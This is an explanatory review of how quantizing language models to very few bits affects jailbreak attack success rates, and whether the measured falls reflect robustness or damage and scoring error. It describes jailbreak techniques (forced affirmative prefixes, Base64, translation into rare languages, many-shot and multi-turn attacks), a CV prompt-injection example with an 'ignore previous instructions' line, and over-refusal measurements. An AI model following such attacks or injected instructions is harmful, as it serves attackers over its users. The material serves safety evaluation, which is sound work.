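# Why attack success sometimes falls when language models are quantized to very few bits, and whether the fall is real robustness

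## Quantization, attack success and what robustness would mean

Quantization shrinks a language model by storing its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, in fewer bits. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, stores each weight in 16 bits. A quantization program rounds nearly every weight to one of a small set of values and stores a short code for that value instead. The documentation for the *quantize* tool in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, lists the 16-bit weights at 14.96 GiB and a nominally two-bit version at 2.95 GiB. The smaller version also produced text almost three times as fast. The full-precision model is the original 16-bit model, and a quantized copy is a low-bit version of it made by one method with one setting. Extreme quantization means rounding the weights to three bits or fewer.

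Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers test that training by attacking the model and measuring how often the attack works. If a model's two-bit copy has a lower attack success rate than the full-precision original, the copy may be safer, since rounding can shift a model toward refusal. But the rate could also be lower because the copy was too damaged to do what the attacker asked, because the scoring software misread broken text, or because the attacker had tuned the attack on the original and the tuning did not carry over. Researchers have studied the question mostly on open models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters, and their findings may not hold for larger ones.

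### Rounding weights to a few bits

A code of b bits can take 2^b values, which is sixteen at four bits and four at two. The simplest scheme spaces those values evenly between the smallest and the largest weight that they have to cover. The gap between neighbouring values is the step:

step = (max − min) / (2^b − 1)

Each weight then moves to the nearest value. A weight inside the range moves by at most half a step, according to *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026), a survey of ways to prepare weights for rounding.

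If weights lie between −1 and 1, the step at four bits is 2/15, or 0.133, and the largest rounding error is 0.067. At two bits the step grows to 2/3, or 0.667, and the largest error to 0.333. A weight of 0.05 moves to 0.067 at four bits, which hardly matters. At two bits the only available values are −1, −0.333, 0.333 and 1, so the same weight moves to 0.333, more than six times its original value.

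Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, models the rounding error as spread evenly across one step, which gives it a variance of step²/12. Moving from four bits to two makes the step five times as wide, so the error variance becomes 25 times as large. Kurt's rule of thumb, a factor of about four for each bit, gives only 16 because it ignores the "− 1" in the step-size formula, which is negligible at eight bits but considerable at two. The even-spread model is an approximation for fine grids, so 25 is a rough guide for real weights on a two-bit grid.

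Four values would be far too few for a whole weight matrix, so quantizers divide each row into groups, commonly of 32 to 128 weights, and give each group its own step (the "scale") and often its own offset. Large weights in one group then don't affect the step in any other group, as *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts* (2026) explains, but they still enlarge the step in their own. Jokar gives the example of sixteen weights, fifteen of them ordinary and one several times larger. If we assume the ordinary weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1, a two-bit grid covering them alone has a step of 0.067. Adding a single weight of 1 increases the step to 0.367. Every ordinary weight below about 0.083 is then rounded to −0.1, which erases nearly all the differences between the ordinary weights.

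When every group of g weights has its own 16-bit scale, a b-bit model takes up about b + 16/g bits per weight, according to *SchurQuant* (2026). At the usual group size of 128, the scales add 0.125 bits per weight, so a "two-bit" copy takes up about 2.125.

A few names recur in the experiments:

- GPTQ rounds some of a layer's weights, then adjusts the remaining ones to offset the error in the layer's output; *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) analyses a simplified version of the procedure.
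- AWQ looks at the activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes as it reads text) to find the weights that matter most, and scales those to protect them from rounding, as the documentation from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, puts it.
- GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, and its levels have names such as Q2_K, Q4_K_M and Q8_0. The digit is the nominal number of bits, K marks a family that nests small groups inside blocks of 256 weights, and a last letter S, M or L stands for a small, medium or large variant.

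The number in a GGUF quantization name is lower than the average number of bits per weight. For Llama-3.1-8B, llama.cpp's documentation lists 3.16 bits per weight for Q2_K, 4.89 for Q4_K_M and 8.50 for Q8_0. The averages are higher because the files also store scales and keep some parts of the model at higher precision. A Q2_K copy has about one more bit per weight than a two-bit GPTQ copy with groups of 128, so a result from one should not replace a result from the other. Q2_K and the Q3_K levels count as extreme quantization by their nominal width, though nearly all of them average more than three bits.

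Even the true number of bits per weight doesn't determine how well a quantized model works. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, quantized Qwen2.5-3B with AWQ and with GPTQ, both at 4.50 bits per weight, and compared the probability that each copy assigned to replies the original model had generated. On average, the AWQ copy assigned each token (a word or piece of a word) about 8% less probability than the original did, while the GPTQ copy assigned roughly 11,000 times less. The GPTQ copy was broken, even though it had the same bit width and file layout as the working AWQ copy, and Kaya left it out of the safety comparison. Its replies to harmful requests would have been mostly useless to an attacker.

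### Attacks, judges and the attack success rate

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model give help it was trained to refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a transformation of a plain harmful request. For instance, the attacker might add an order to begin the answer with "Sure, here's", or encode the request in Base64. The attacker can develop the transformation on the target model, or develop it on a different model and then use it on the target.

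A prompt injection attack places instructions in text that a model reads while doing another task. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate with no direct access to the system hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. The attack works if the model follows that line instead of the recruiter's instructions. The line need not ask for anything harmful in itself, so the model's training to refuse harmful requests may not apply.

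A model refuses when it declines to do what a prompt asks, and over-refuses when it declines harmless requests. Testers measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Kaya used 250 safe questions from a test set called XSTest and 210 harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) uses "over-refusal" differently, for a quantized copy whose quality falls by at least five points while its refusals rise by at least five. A copy can meet this definition without ever being tested on harmless requests.

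A judge decides whether each attack worked. The judge may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, another language model or a person. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that the judge counts as having worked. Many studies allow several attempts at each harmful request and count the request as a success if any of them works. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the number of attempts matters: an attack with a 1% chance per attempt succeeds at least once in 90 independent attempts about 60% of the time. The success rates for two copies of a model are comparable only if the attacker had the same number of attempts at each and both copies generated replies with the same settings.

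The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, gave them to three open models and translated the replies back into English. The attack's ASR was 96.0% when the judge was a phrase list, which counts any reply without a stock refusal as a success, and 2.7% when the judge was a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. For one of the three models, the researchers read the 50 final replies that a scoring model had picked out and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor any help. None of these models was a two-bit copy, but judges also disagree about the broken text that two-bit copies produce.

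### What goes into the rate

An attacker gets useful help from a model only if the model goes along with the request and is also able to carry it out. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a widely adopted judge on that observation. It records whether the reply is a refusal, rates how specific and how convincing the content is, rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1, and combines them:

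score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores zero. An incoherent reply, one that is repetitive, garbled or off the subject, also scores zero because it contains nothing specific or convincing. Scoring both as zero is right as a measure of what the attacker gained, since neither reply is useful to them, but the score alone cannot distinguish a model that refused from one that failed to produce a coherent reply.

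Adding the judge to Souly and colleagues' two conditions gives a product of three chances:

ASR ≈ attempt rate × completion rate × detection rate

The attempt rate is the chance that the model tries to comply with the attack. The completion rate is the chance that it can do the task if it tries. The detection rate is the chance that the judge labels a successful attack as successful. Rounding can lower any of the three. Damage to the model lowers the completion rate, and a judge that fails to recognise help in clumsy or misspelt text lowers the detection rate, but neither change means that the model refuses more often. A fall in the attempt rate means more refusal only if refusals have replaced the attempts.

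The product leaves out one kind of error. A judge can also count a failed attack as a success, and Chouldechova and colleagues give the full expression. Write α for the true success rate, which is the attempt rate times the completion rate. Then the ASR a tester should expect is

ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR, the true-positive rate, is the detection rate, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of failed attacks that the judge wrongly passes. In their example two systems both have a true success rate of 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. One system still comes out with an ASR of 0.46 and the other with 0.60. The figures work out if the judge catches 76% of real successes and wrongly passes 16% of failures on one system, against 90% and 30% on the other.

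When a model is badly damaged, false positives can outnumber real successes because nearly all its replies are failures. Suppose 5% of attacks truly succeed and the judge wrongly passes one failure in ten. False positives then add 9.5 points to the ASR, and real successes add at most 5. The same damage can therefore lower the measured rate by making attacks fail, or raise it by producing text that the judge misclassifies as compliance. It is a strong assumption that a judge has the same error rates on the original model and its two-bit copy, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system.

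### An invented example

The figures below are made up. A tester sends the same 200 harmful prompts, once each, to a full-precision model and to its two-bit copy, and a perfect judge sorts the replies.

| | Full precision | Two-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 120 | 30 |
| Useful harmful replies | 70 | 20 |
| Incoherent replies | 10 | 150 |
| ASR | 35% | 10% |
| Attempt rate, counting every reply that is not a refusal | 40% | 85% |
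| Completion rate | 87.5% | 11.8% |

The ASR falls from 35% to 10%, which would look like a large improvement in safety on a chart of attack success against bits. But refusals also fall by three quarters, from 120 to 30, and the user, or the public, is protected because 150 replies are rubbish.

The attempt rates in the table count incoherent replies as attempts to help, but some of the copy's 150 incoherent replies may be garbled refusals. Among coherent replies alone, the original refused 120 of 190 (63%) and the copy refused 30 of 50 (60%). On this reading, the copy is about as inclined to refuse as before, but most of its replies come out incoherent, whether it was setting out to help or to refuse. On the table's convention, it has become far more willing to go along with attacks. The counts fit either interpretation, and they offer no evidence that the copy has become better at refusing.

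If a list of refusal phrases replaces the perfect judge, every reply that is not a recognisable refusal counts as a successful attack, so the original scores 40% and the copy 85%. On the same replies, the copy that looked much safer now looks much more dangerous. Reporting the three counts side by side would have prevented both mistakes. Kaya's main judge comes close to that by labelling each reply as complying, partly complying, not complying or incoherent.

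### What would count as robustness

This was less of a problem in earlier work on image classifiers, which usually measured robustness by accuracy under attack, the share of tampered images that the network still labels correctly. Damage to the network lowers that share. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) reported that accuracy under attack fell by 25.3% and 9.2% in two comparisons at five bits, and the drop rightly counted against quantization. Attack success rate (ASR) counts the attacker's successes, so a language model that answers every prompt with a row of commas has an ASR of zero. Any sensible definition of robustness therefore has to include how well the model does its ordinary work.

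That work includes harmless requests that look suspicious. Kaya found that a four-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original, a real drop from a model that still functioned. The copy's refusal rate on harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks also rose by 5.7 percentage points. It had become more likely to refuse requests written in that style, including some from legitimate users. Testing capability (how well the model does ordinary harmless tasks) is also necessary, but it cannot replace a test of refusal. Kadadekar found nine of 51 combinations of model and format in which text quality stayed within two points of the baseline or improved while refusal of harmful requests fell by at least ten points.

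Attack success depends on the attacker's method as much as on the prompts. Some attacks use gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would change the output. Rounding turns a smooth function into a staircase that is flat almost everywhere, so gradients computed through it vanish or become erratic. The attack then stalls, which makes the network look resistant. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) calls this a "false sense of security", because the attacker can switch to a search that needs no gradients, or prepare the attack on the full-precision model and transfer it to the quantized one. A transferred attack can also fail, but if someone tuned it to the original model's exact weights, a low success rate on the quantized copy may show only that nobody has yet tuned an attack to the copy.

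Robustness means resisting attacks, including those adapted to the model being tested, while still doing legitimate tasks. Against a jailbreak, the model must withhold the harmful help and still answer harmless questions coherently. Against a prompt injection, it must ignore the injected instructions and finish the user's task. A two-bit model is more robust than its full-precision original if it resists attacks better without doing worse on legitimate tasks, and if it still resists better when the attacks are designed for the two-bit model.

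## What happens to attack success as bits are removed

Removing bits can raise or lower attack success, and a clear fall is uncommon at three bits or fewer. The most detailed results come from Kadadekar's matrix of 51 combinations of model and format, twelve of which have nominal widths of two or three bits. Three of those twelve refused more prompts than the higher-precision baseline when refusals were counted with a list of refusal phrases, and four did when a language model judged the responses. Only one refused more by both measures, with an increase of one prompt out of 220 by the phrase list and four by the judge. Longer attacks, which use many examples or several turns of conversation, usually succeeded more often at the lowest precision.

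### Six models at two and three bits

Kadadekar tested Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion, Mistral-7B, and Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion. Two Banterhearts reports from the same project, *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026) and *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), give the results for each copy. Each copy answered 220 harmful prompts, of which 100 were plain requests and 120 were jailbreaks. The temperature was zero, so the model always picked the most probable next token.

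The reports give refusal rates. If every reply that isn't a refusal counts as a successful attack, the ASR is 100% minus the refusal rate. Banterhearts measured refusal both with a list of about 15 phrase patterns and with a judge model, which was Qwen2.5-7B for the Llama copies in the table below and Gemma 3 12B for the others. The last column shows the change in BERTScore, which measures capability by comparing the meaning of a model's answers on ordinary tasks with that of reference answers.

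| Model and level | Refusal by phrase list | Refusal by judge | Change in BERTScore (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q3_K_S | 93.6% → 80.0% | 100.0% → 96.4% | +1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q2_K | 93.6% → 36.8% | 100.0% → 97.7% | −9.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Q3_K_S | 76.4% → 95.0% | 100.0% → 100.0% | −3.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Q2_K | 76.4% → 92.7% | 100.0% → 100.0% | −0.2 |
| Phi-2, Q3_K_S | 58.6% → 56.4% | 70.0% → 78.2% | −0.5 |
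| Phi-2, Q2_K | 58.6% → 55.0% | 70.0% → 79.1% | +2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Q3_K_S | 84.1% → 84.5% | 91.8% → 93.6% | −1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Q2_K | 84.1% → 34.1% | 91.8% → 82.9% | −14.2 |
| Mistral-7B, Q3_K_S | 23.6% → 19.1% | 91.3% → 90.0% | +0.9 |
| Mistral-7B, Q2_K | 23.6% → 12.3% | 91.3% → 82.9% | −2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q3_K_S | 93.2% → 84.5% | 99.8% → 100.0% | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q2_K | 93.2% → 80.9% | 99.8% → 96.1% | +2.4 |

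The figure before each arrow is for the full-precision model, except for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, where it is for the eight-bit Q8_0 copy.

At Q2_K, the refusal rate measured with the phrase list fell by 3.6 to 56.8 points in five of the six models and rose by 16.4 points in Llama-3.2-3B. The rate measured with the judge fell by 2.3 to 8.9 points in four models, did not change in Llama-3.2-3B and rose by 9.1 points in Phi-2. The direction of the change therefore varies between models even when the format, prompts and scorer are the same.

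The size of the change also depends on the scorer. The Q2_K copy of Llama-3.2-1B failed to refuse 63% of the harmful prompts according to the phrase list, but only 2% according to the judge. Banterhearts suggests that low-bit copies phrase their refusals in ways the list misses, or produce garbled text that the list misclassifies. A phrase list can also be wrong when quantization hasn't damaged the model. The list missed about two-thirds of Mistral-7B's replies even at eight bits, because that model words its refusals in a more hedged way.

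Most of the increases are also too small for a test of this size to establish. Banterhearts calculated that the test could reliably detect changes of about 18.3 points or more. Only one increase in the table is larger than that. Attack success on Llama-3.2-3B at Q3_K_S rose by 18.6 points when scored by the phrase list, but it did not rise when scored by the judge.

### The copies that refused more

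Of the models in the matrix, Llama-3.2-3B comes closest to becoming safer at very few bits. An ASR based on the phrase list would fall from 23.6% at full precision to 5.0% at Q3_K_S and 7.3% at Q2_K, but one based on the judge would be zero at all three precisions.

Banterhearts gives two conflicting explanations. The first is that the model defaults to refusing everything as its output becomes less coherent. The second is that the model's willingness to refuse never changed, and garbled text at low precision happened to match phrases on the list. The judge's labels are hard to reconcile with either. If the labels are right, the original model already refused every prompt, so refusal could not increase. The copies would differ from the original only in wording, with more of their refusals using phrases on the list. If the low-bit replies were garbled, the judge was wrong to label them all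 refusals. Someone would have to read the replies to settle this.

For Phi-2, the scorers disagree in the opposite direction. Its refusal rate rose by 8.2 points at Q3_K_S and 9.1 at Q2_K according to the judge, but fell slightly at both levels according to the phrase list. Banterhearts suggests that the judge may have mistaken garbled Q2_K text for refusals. Phi-2's refusals also became about 46 tokens shorter at Q2_K, which Banterhearts considers a possible sign that the output had collapsed. But Phi-2's BERTScore improved by 2.7 points, which would be surprising if the model were badly broken.

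Banterhearts lists no copies in Kadadekar's "over-refusal" category, which requires quality to fall and refusals to rise by at least five points each. Llama-3.2-3B at Q3_K_S came closest. Its refusal rate, measured with the phrase list, rose by at least five points, but its BERTScore fell by only 3.9.

The copies that did lose five points of quality, by contrast, refused less than their originals. Banterhearts gives exact figures for four of them, which refused less by both scorers: Llama-3.2-1B at Q2_K, and Qwen2.5-1.5B at Q2_K, in four-bit AWQ and in four-bit GPTQ. The AWQ and GPTQ copies of Qwen2.5-7B must also belong to this group, because they lost about 14 and 19 points of refusal by the phrase list, and Kadadekar would have flagged them as dangerous copies with intact quality if their quality had stayed within five points of the baseline. In these small models, serious damage to ordinary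 output always came with fewer recognised refusals, which is evidence against the idea that a damaged model tends to fall back on refusing.

Six copies are a small sample, though, and the result depends on the measure of quality. Banterhearts also scored the coherence of each copy's answers. For Llama-3.2-3B, coherence fell substantially at Q3_K_S and Q2_K, the two levels at which the phrase list matched more refusals, so a category based on coherence might not have been empty.

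### Refusals lost while quality held

Seven of the nine "hidden-danger" copies, in which refusal fell by at least ten points while text quality held up, are four-bit AWQ or GPTQ copies. The other two are Llama-3.2-1B at Q3_K_S and Qwen2.5-7B at Q2_K. Kadadekar classified them using refusal figures that match the phrase-list results in the technical reports. The judge's scores show refusal falling only 3.6 points in each of those two copies, so the hidden-danger category at three bits or fewer depends on the phrase list.

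The five hidden-danger copies with the largest losses are all at four bits, and both scorers found the losses:

| Four-bit copy | Change in refusal, phrase list | Change in refusal, judge | Change in BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | −68.2 | −44.3 | +8.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | −61.8 | −37.4 | +8.3 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | −55.5 | −28.1 | +3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −22.7 | −22.7 | −0.8 |
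| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | −20.9 | −21.8 | 0.0 |

For the two Llama models, Qwen2.5-7B labelled the originals' replies and Gemma 3 labelled those of the AWQ and GPTQ copies, so the judge changed along with the copy. Kadadekar also had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 replies from across the matrix. It agreed with the main judge on 89.9% of them, and according to Banterhearts it found almost the same average loss of refusals in the AWQ and GPTQ copies, 34.4 points against the main judge's 34.5. The change of judge therefore probably does not explain the losses. This check is less convincing for individual copies. Banterhearts reports that all nine hidden-danger copies kept their classification, but gives their losses under Claude Sonnet 4 as 0.9 to 14.1 points. At least one of them would miss the ten-point threshold on those labels, and the range is hard to reconcile with an average of 34.4.

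The gains in quality are stranger, because rounding a model's weights should not make its answers much better. BERTScore rose by more than eight points in both four-bit copies of Llama-3.2-1B. Banterhearts attributes this to the copies complying with harmful prompts, which produces longer and more fluent text than refusing. That can't be right, because the quality scores come from separate, ordinary tasks such as summarising and answering questions.

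A difference in software is a more plausible cause. The AWQ and GPTQ copies ran in the Transformers library, while their baselines ran in Ollama, a program built on llama.cpp. Banterhearts lists this among the study's limitations. Any difference between the two programs, such as how they presented the prompt to the model, could have changed both quality and refusal. Running the full-precision model in Transformers as well would show how much of the loss came from rounding.

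### Other results at four bits

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, reached a much more reassuring result with some of the same methods. They tested nine chat models from six families at full precision, in eight-bit GPTQ and in four-bit AWQ, at six temperatures from 0 to 1. A group of six models judged about 322,000 replies from 161 configurations.

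Seven of the nine models had the same or lower ASR after quantization to four bits. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, whose ASR rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. It had the weakest defences of the nine at full precision. Prasad and Pal describe ordinary quantization as "usually safety-neutral". That is a better summary than saying it makes models safer, because the seven include models whose ASR did not change.

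They also examined whether a higher temperature, which makes token choice more random, amplifies any harm from quantization. The combined effect was usually no larger than the sum of the two separate effects. Temperature was a greater concern than quantization. In vulnerable models, raising it made the outcome for a given prompt vary much more between samples, even when the average ASR barely changed. A difference of a few points between a model and its quantized copy could therefore be chance if the tester drew only one reply per prompt at a high temperature.

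Prasad and Pal's results are difficult to reconcile with Kadadekar's. Four-bit AWQ was harmless for most of Prasad and Pal's models, but in Kadadekar's study it lowered the refusal rates of all five models, by 14 to 62 points on the phrase list. The studies used different models, prompts and judges, and Kadadekar's AWQ comparison has the software problem. Kadadekar's results for Q4_K_M, where the quantized copy and its baseline ran in the same program, are much closer to Prasad and Pal's. At that level, the refusal rate measured by the judge stayed within three points of the baseline for all six models.

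Older work found mixed effects. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) attacked models with small random changes to harmful prompts. Eight-bit quantization of both weights and activations preserved safety, while four-bit weights tended to reduce it, by 10.5% for Llama 3. Model size mattered more, with the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 being 23.2% less safe on average than the 1.5-billion-parameter version. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), Hong and colleagues found in 2024 that compression can either weaken a model's tendency to refuse or accidentally strengthen it. In some of their cases, a four-bit model was at least as trustworthy as the original, while coarser compression did worse.

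### Attacks with many examples or several turns

A harmful request on its own is a weak attack, and many of the models above refused nearly all such requests. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 140* (2026) covers a stronger attack, in which the prompt also contains up to 128 examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The test used 50 harmful requests, each tried with two layouts of the examples, on four models at six GGUF quantization levels.

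With 128 examples, the attack worked on Qwen2.5-1.5B 40.0% of the time at Q8_0 and 99.0% of the time at Q2_K. The three Llama models were far more resistant at higher precision, with an ASR of no more than 4.0% at Q4_K_M and above. At Q2_K their resistance broke down:

| Model | Highest ASR at Q4_K_M or above | ASR at Q2_K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2% or less | up to 72% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2% or less | 41% with 128 examples |
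| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 46% with 16 examples |

Banterhearts made 100 comparisons between Q8_0 and lower levels. Fifteen were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and all of them involved Q2_K or Q3_K_M. But quantization level accounted for only 17.9% of the variation in attack success. Most of the variation, 65.7%, came from differences between individual requests that the other factors did not explain, so testing each copy on different harmful requests could easily give misleading results.

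The result for Llama-3.1-8B shows how much a measured ASR depends on the attacker's choices. The 46% is an average of two layouts. With 16 examples, one never worked on the Q2_K copy and the other worked 92% of the time. A tester who tried only the unsuccessful layout would have recorded an ASR of zero and might have concluded that the copy was highly resistant. Attack success also fell when the prompt grew from 16 examples to 64 and 128. Banterhearts attributes the decline to the model losing track of the examples in very long prompts. If so, the model appeared to resist the longest attacks partly because it failed to follow them.

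In a related experiment, harmless text preceded the harmful request. Attack success was again higher at lower precision in all four models, and with the longest harmless passage, the ASR for Qwen2.5-1.5B at Q2_K reached 100%.

Banterhearts' *Technical Report 139* (2026) found less uniform results for attacks spread over several turns of conversation. It tested the same four models at the same six levels, using eight attack strategies (two of them controls) in 9,600 conversations. At Q2_K, three of the strategies succeeded every time on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and one succeeded 86% of the time on Llama-3.2-1B. Llama-3.2-3B resisted best overall. For Llama-3.1-8B, the unstable range was Q4_K_M to Q3_K_M, above the lowest level. Precision affected attack success for all eight strategies, but Banterhearts rejected the claim that fewer bits always make these attacks more effective.

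*Conclusive Report 138-143*, a synthesis of the project's later experiments, describes quantization below Q3_K_S as catastrophic for safety. That description fits the many-example attack better than the single requests, for which the judge's refusal rate at Q2_K stayed within ten points of the baseline in all six models. The exact figures for the longer attacks are also uncertain. In the many-example test, the judge was Qwen2.5-7B, from the same family as the most vulnerable model, and at Q2_K its verdicts matched the phrase list's on only 63.5% of replies. The multi-turn results relied mainly on the phrase list, which counts incoherent replies as successful attacks. Incoherent text may therefore account for some of the measured rise at Q2_K, and it may also account for some of a measured fall.

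### Low-bit storage of the attention cache

Programs that serve language models can also save memory by quantizing the key–value cache. The cache holds intermediate results for the text a model has already read, so the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Quantizing the cache leaves the weights unchanged, but the model then works from less precise intermediate results.

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, measured the effect on eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, using 1,894 prompts. Low-bit caches could remove refusals while barely changing the usual quality measures. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose to only 1.03 times its original value. The bit width at which refusals began to collapse differed by up to four bits between model families,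 and they found no bit width that was safe for all of them.

These results include models well above 8 billion parameters, and they show that losing refusals at low precision is not limited to small models or to one compression method. They don't show the effect of rounding the weights to two bits, because the error enters somewhere other than the weights.

### One model with several results

Experiments on Llama-3.2-3B show that the number of bits alone does not predict whether attack success rises or falls. At four bits, Kaya's MXFP4 copy complied with fewer jailbreaks than the original, but the refusal rates of Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies fell by more than 20 points. The Q4_K_M copy's refusal rate fell by ten points when measured with the phrase list, but did not fall when measured by the judge.

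On single requests, the same model at Q2_K looked either safer than the original or unchanged, depending on the scorer. But when the prompt included 128 examples of compliance, attacks succeeded 41% of the time at Q2_K and never at Q4_K_M. A lower ASR on one set of prompts did not mean the model could resist another kind of attack.

So the quantization method, the attack and the scorer can each reverse the result for a single model. ASR can fall at very few bits, but other outcomes are possible, and testers can't infer the cause of a fall from the bit width. They have to find out what the quantized model did in place of the replies that used to count as successes.

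### What the tests leave out

No copy in Kadadekar's matrix really averages two bits per weight. One Banterhearts report gives Q2_K as 2.5 bits per weight and another gives it as 3.35, which is closer to llama.cpp's own figure. The AWQ and GPTQ copies were all at four bits, as were the lowest-precision copies in Prasad and Pal's study. A two-bit GPTQ copy could be much more damaged than any copy in the table, and attacks on it might fail far more often.

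Large models are mostly missing too. The largest model in Kadadekar's matrix has 7.6 billion parameters, and the largest in *Conclusive Report 138-143* has 14.8 billion. Xu and colleagues tested larger models, but only with a quantized cache.

Kadadekar and Banterhearts tested harmful requests and jailbreaks, but neither the matrix nor the longer attacks included prompt injection. In the many-example test, the attacker did not adapt to the model's replies. These results can be hard to combine with those of other studies because the number of attempts varies so much. *Q-resafe* (2025), for example, describes generating 49 replies to each request with different sampling settings, while Kadadekar's copies gave one reply at temperature zero.

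Finally, no person labelled the replies in Kadadekar's matrix. Kadadekar describes only two labels for replies to harmful requests, refusal and compliance, so the judge had to label incoherent replies as one or the other. The published refusal rates do not show how many low-bit replies were too incoherent to be either.

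## How damage from extreme quantization makes attacks fail

An attack can fail because the model can no longer do what the attacker wants. A request for malware fails if the model refuses, but it also fails if the model agrees and writes code that doesn't run, or repeats one word until it reaches its length limit. This kind of damage lowers the completion rate, one of the three factors behind attack success. Harmless requests should then fail too, because the model uses the same damaged weights to answer them.

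### Weak answers at four bits and none at two

In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied what rounding does inside Llama-3.1-8B. They tested simple facts rather than attacks, asking the model to complete sentences such as "The capital of [X] is". The full-precision model completed 7,777 of them correctly, and a four-bit GPTQ copy got 5,661 of those right. At two bits, with the same method and the usual groups of 128 weights, accuracy fell to zero.

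A language model assigns a probability to every token it could produce next. When the four-bit copy made a mistake, the correct answer was usually still among its five most probable tokens. In the two-bit copy, the correct answer ranked in the thousands, and the model tended to produce very common tokens such as "the" or a full stop.

The model has 32 layers, each of which adds its results to a running set of activations for every token. Zhou and colleagues converted the activations after each layer into a guess at the next token. In the four-bit copy, the right answer appeared in the middle and late layers, as it did in the original, but more weakly. It did not appear at any layer of the two-bit copy.

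They then tried to repair the quantized copies by patching, which here meant replacing a copy's activations at the last token of the subject (the name of the country, for example) with the full-precision model's activations at the same place. Patching the early layers of the four-bit copy made the right answer much more probable, so its later layers could still use good information. The same patch did not help the two-bit copy.

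Part of the reason lies in the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that hold much of a model's factual knowledge. Each neuron in a block has a gate:

neuron activation = SiLU(gate input) × (second input)

The SiLU function lets large positive values through almost unchanged and pushes large negative values towards zero, so the sign of the gate input largely determines whether a neuron is on or off. In the two-bit copy, more than 30% of the signs differed from the original's, compared with the 50% expected from random signs.

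The wrong neurons therefore became active. Zhou and colleagues compared the most active 1% of neurons in the original and in the copy, dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. The result was about 0.1 for the two-bit copy, so fewer than one in five of the original's most active neurons were also among the copy's. The direction of the block's output was almost unrelated to the original's. In the four-bit copy, the similarity was about 0.8, even for facts it got wrong.

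Zhou and colleagues call the four-bit failure signal degradation, in which the model's components still work but less precisely, and the two-bit failure computation collapse, in which rounding error stops the components from working. Keeping the first two layers at eight bits and amplifying the model's highest-confidence intermediate prediction recovered 75.2% of the facts the four-bit copy had lost, but neither protecting sensitive weights nor adding a correction computed without training repaired the two-bit copy.

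The patching result is weaker evidence of collapse than it looks, because information patched into an early layer still has to pass through almost thirty damaged layers, and a moderate loss in each could erase it. In a better test, the first layers stayed at four or eight bits and only the later ones were rounded to two. The activations stayed close to the original model's until the first two-bit layer and then diverged immediately, so a two-bit layer fails even when its input is nearly undamaged.

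However, a model fails completely only when several layers in a row are broken. When Zhou and colleagues rounded only the first layer to two bits, the model still got 65.5% of the 5,661 easier facts right. It got 41.7% right with two such layers, 10.7% with four and 2.5% with six. Some information gets past a broken layer because each layer adds to the running activations instead of replacing them.

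Zhou and colleagues found that a two-bit AWQ copy of the same model also scored zero on the facts they tested, so the collapse is not limited to GPTQ. They didn't test harmful requests, so applying their results to attacks is an inference, but a fairly safe one. A model that can't complete a sentence about a capital city can't give working instructions for a complicated crime, and it probably can't produce a clear refusal either.

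### A perfect safety score from a broken model

The clearest example of damage improving a safety score comes from a model quantized to eight bits. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) quantized Google's Gemma-7B with several methods, including SmoothQuant, which rounds both the weights and the activations to eight bits. They gave each copy 315 harmful prompts three times. A judge model labelled every reply safe, unsafe or invalid, where invalid meant that the reply was irrelevant or did not form a natural sentence.

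| Gemma-7B, English prompts | Safe | Unsafe | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 92.9% | 6.9% | 0.2% |
| SmoothQuant, 8 bits | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.8% |
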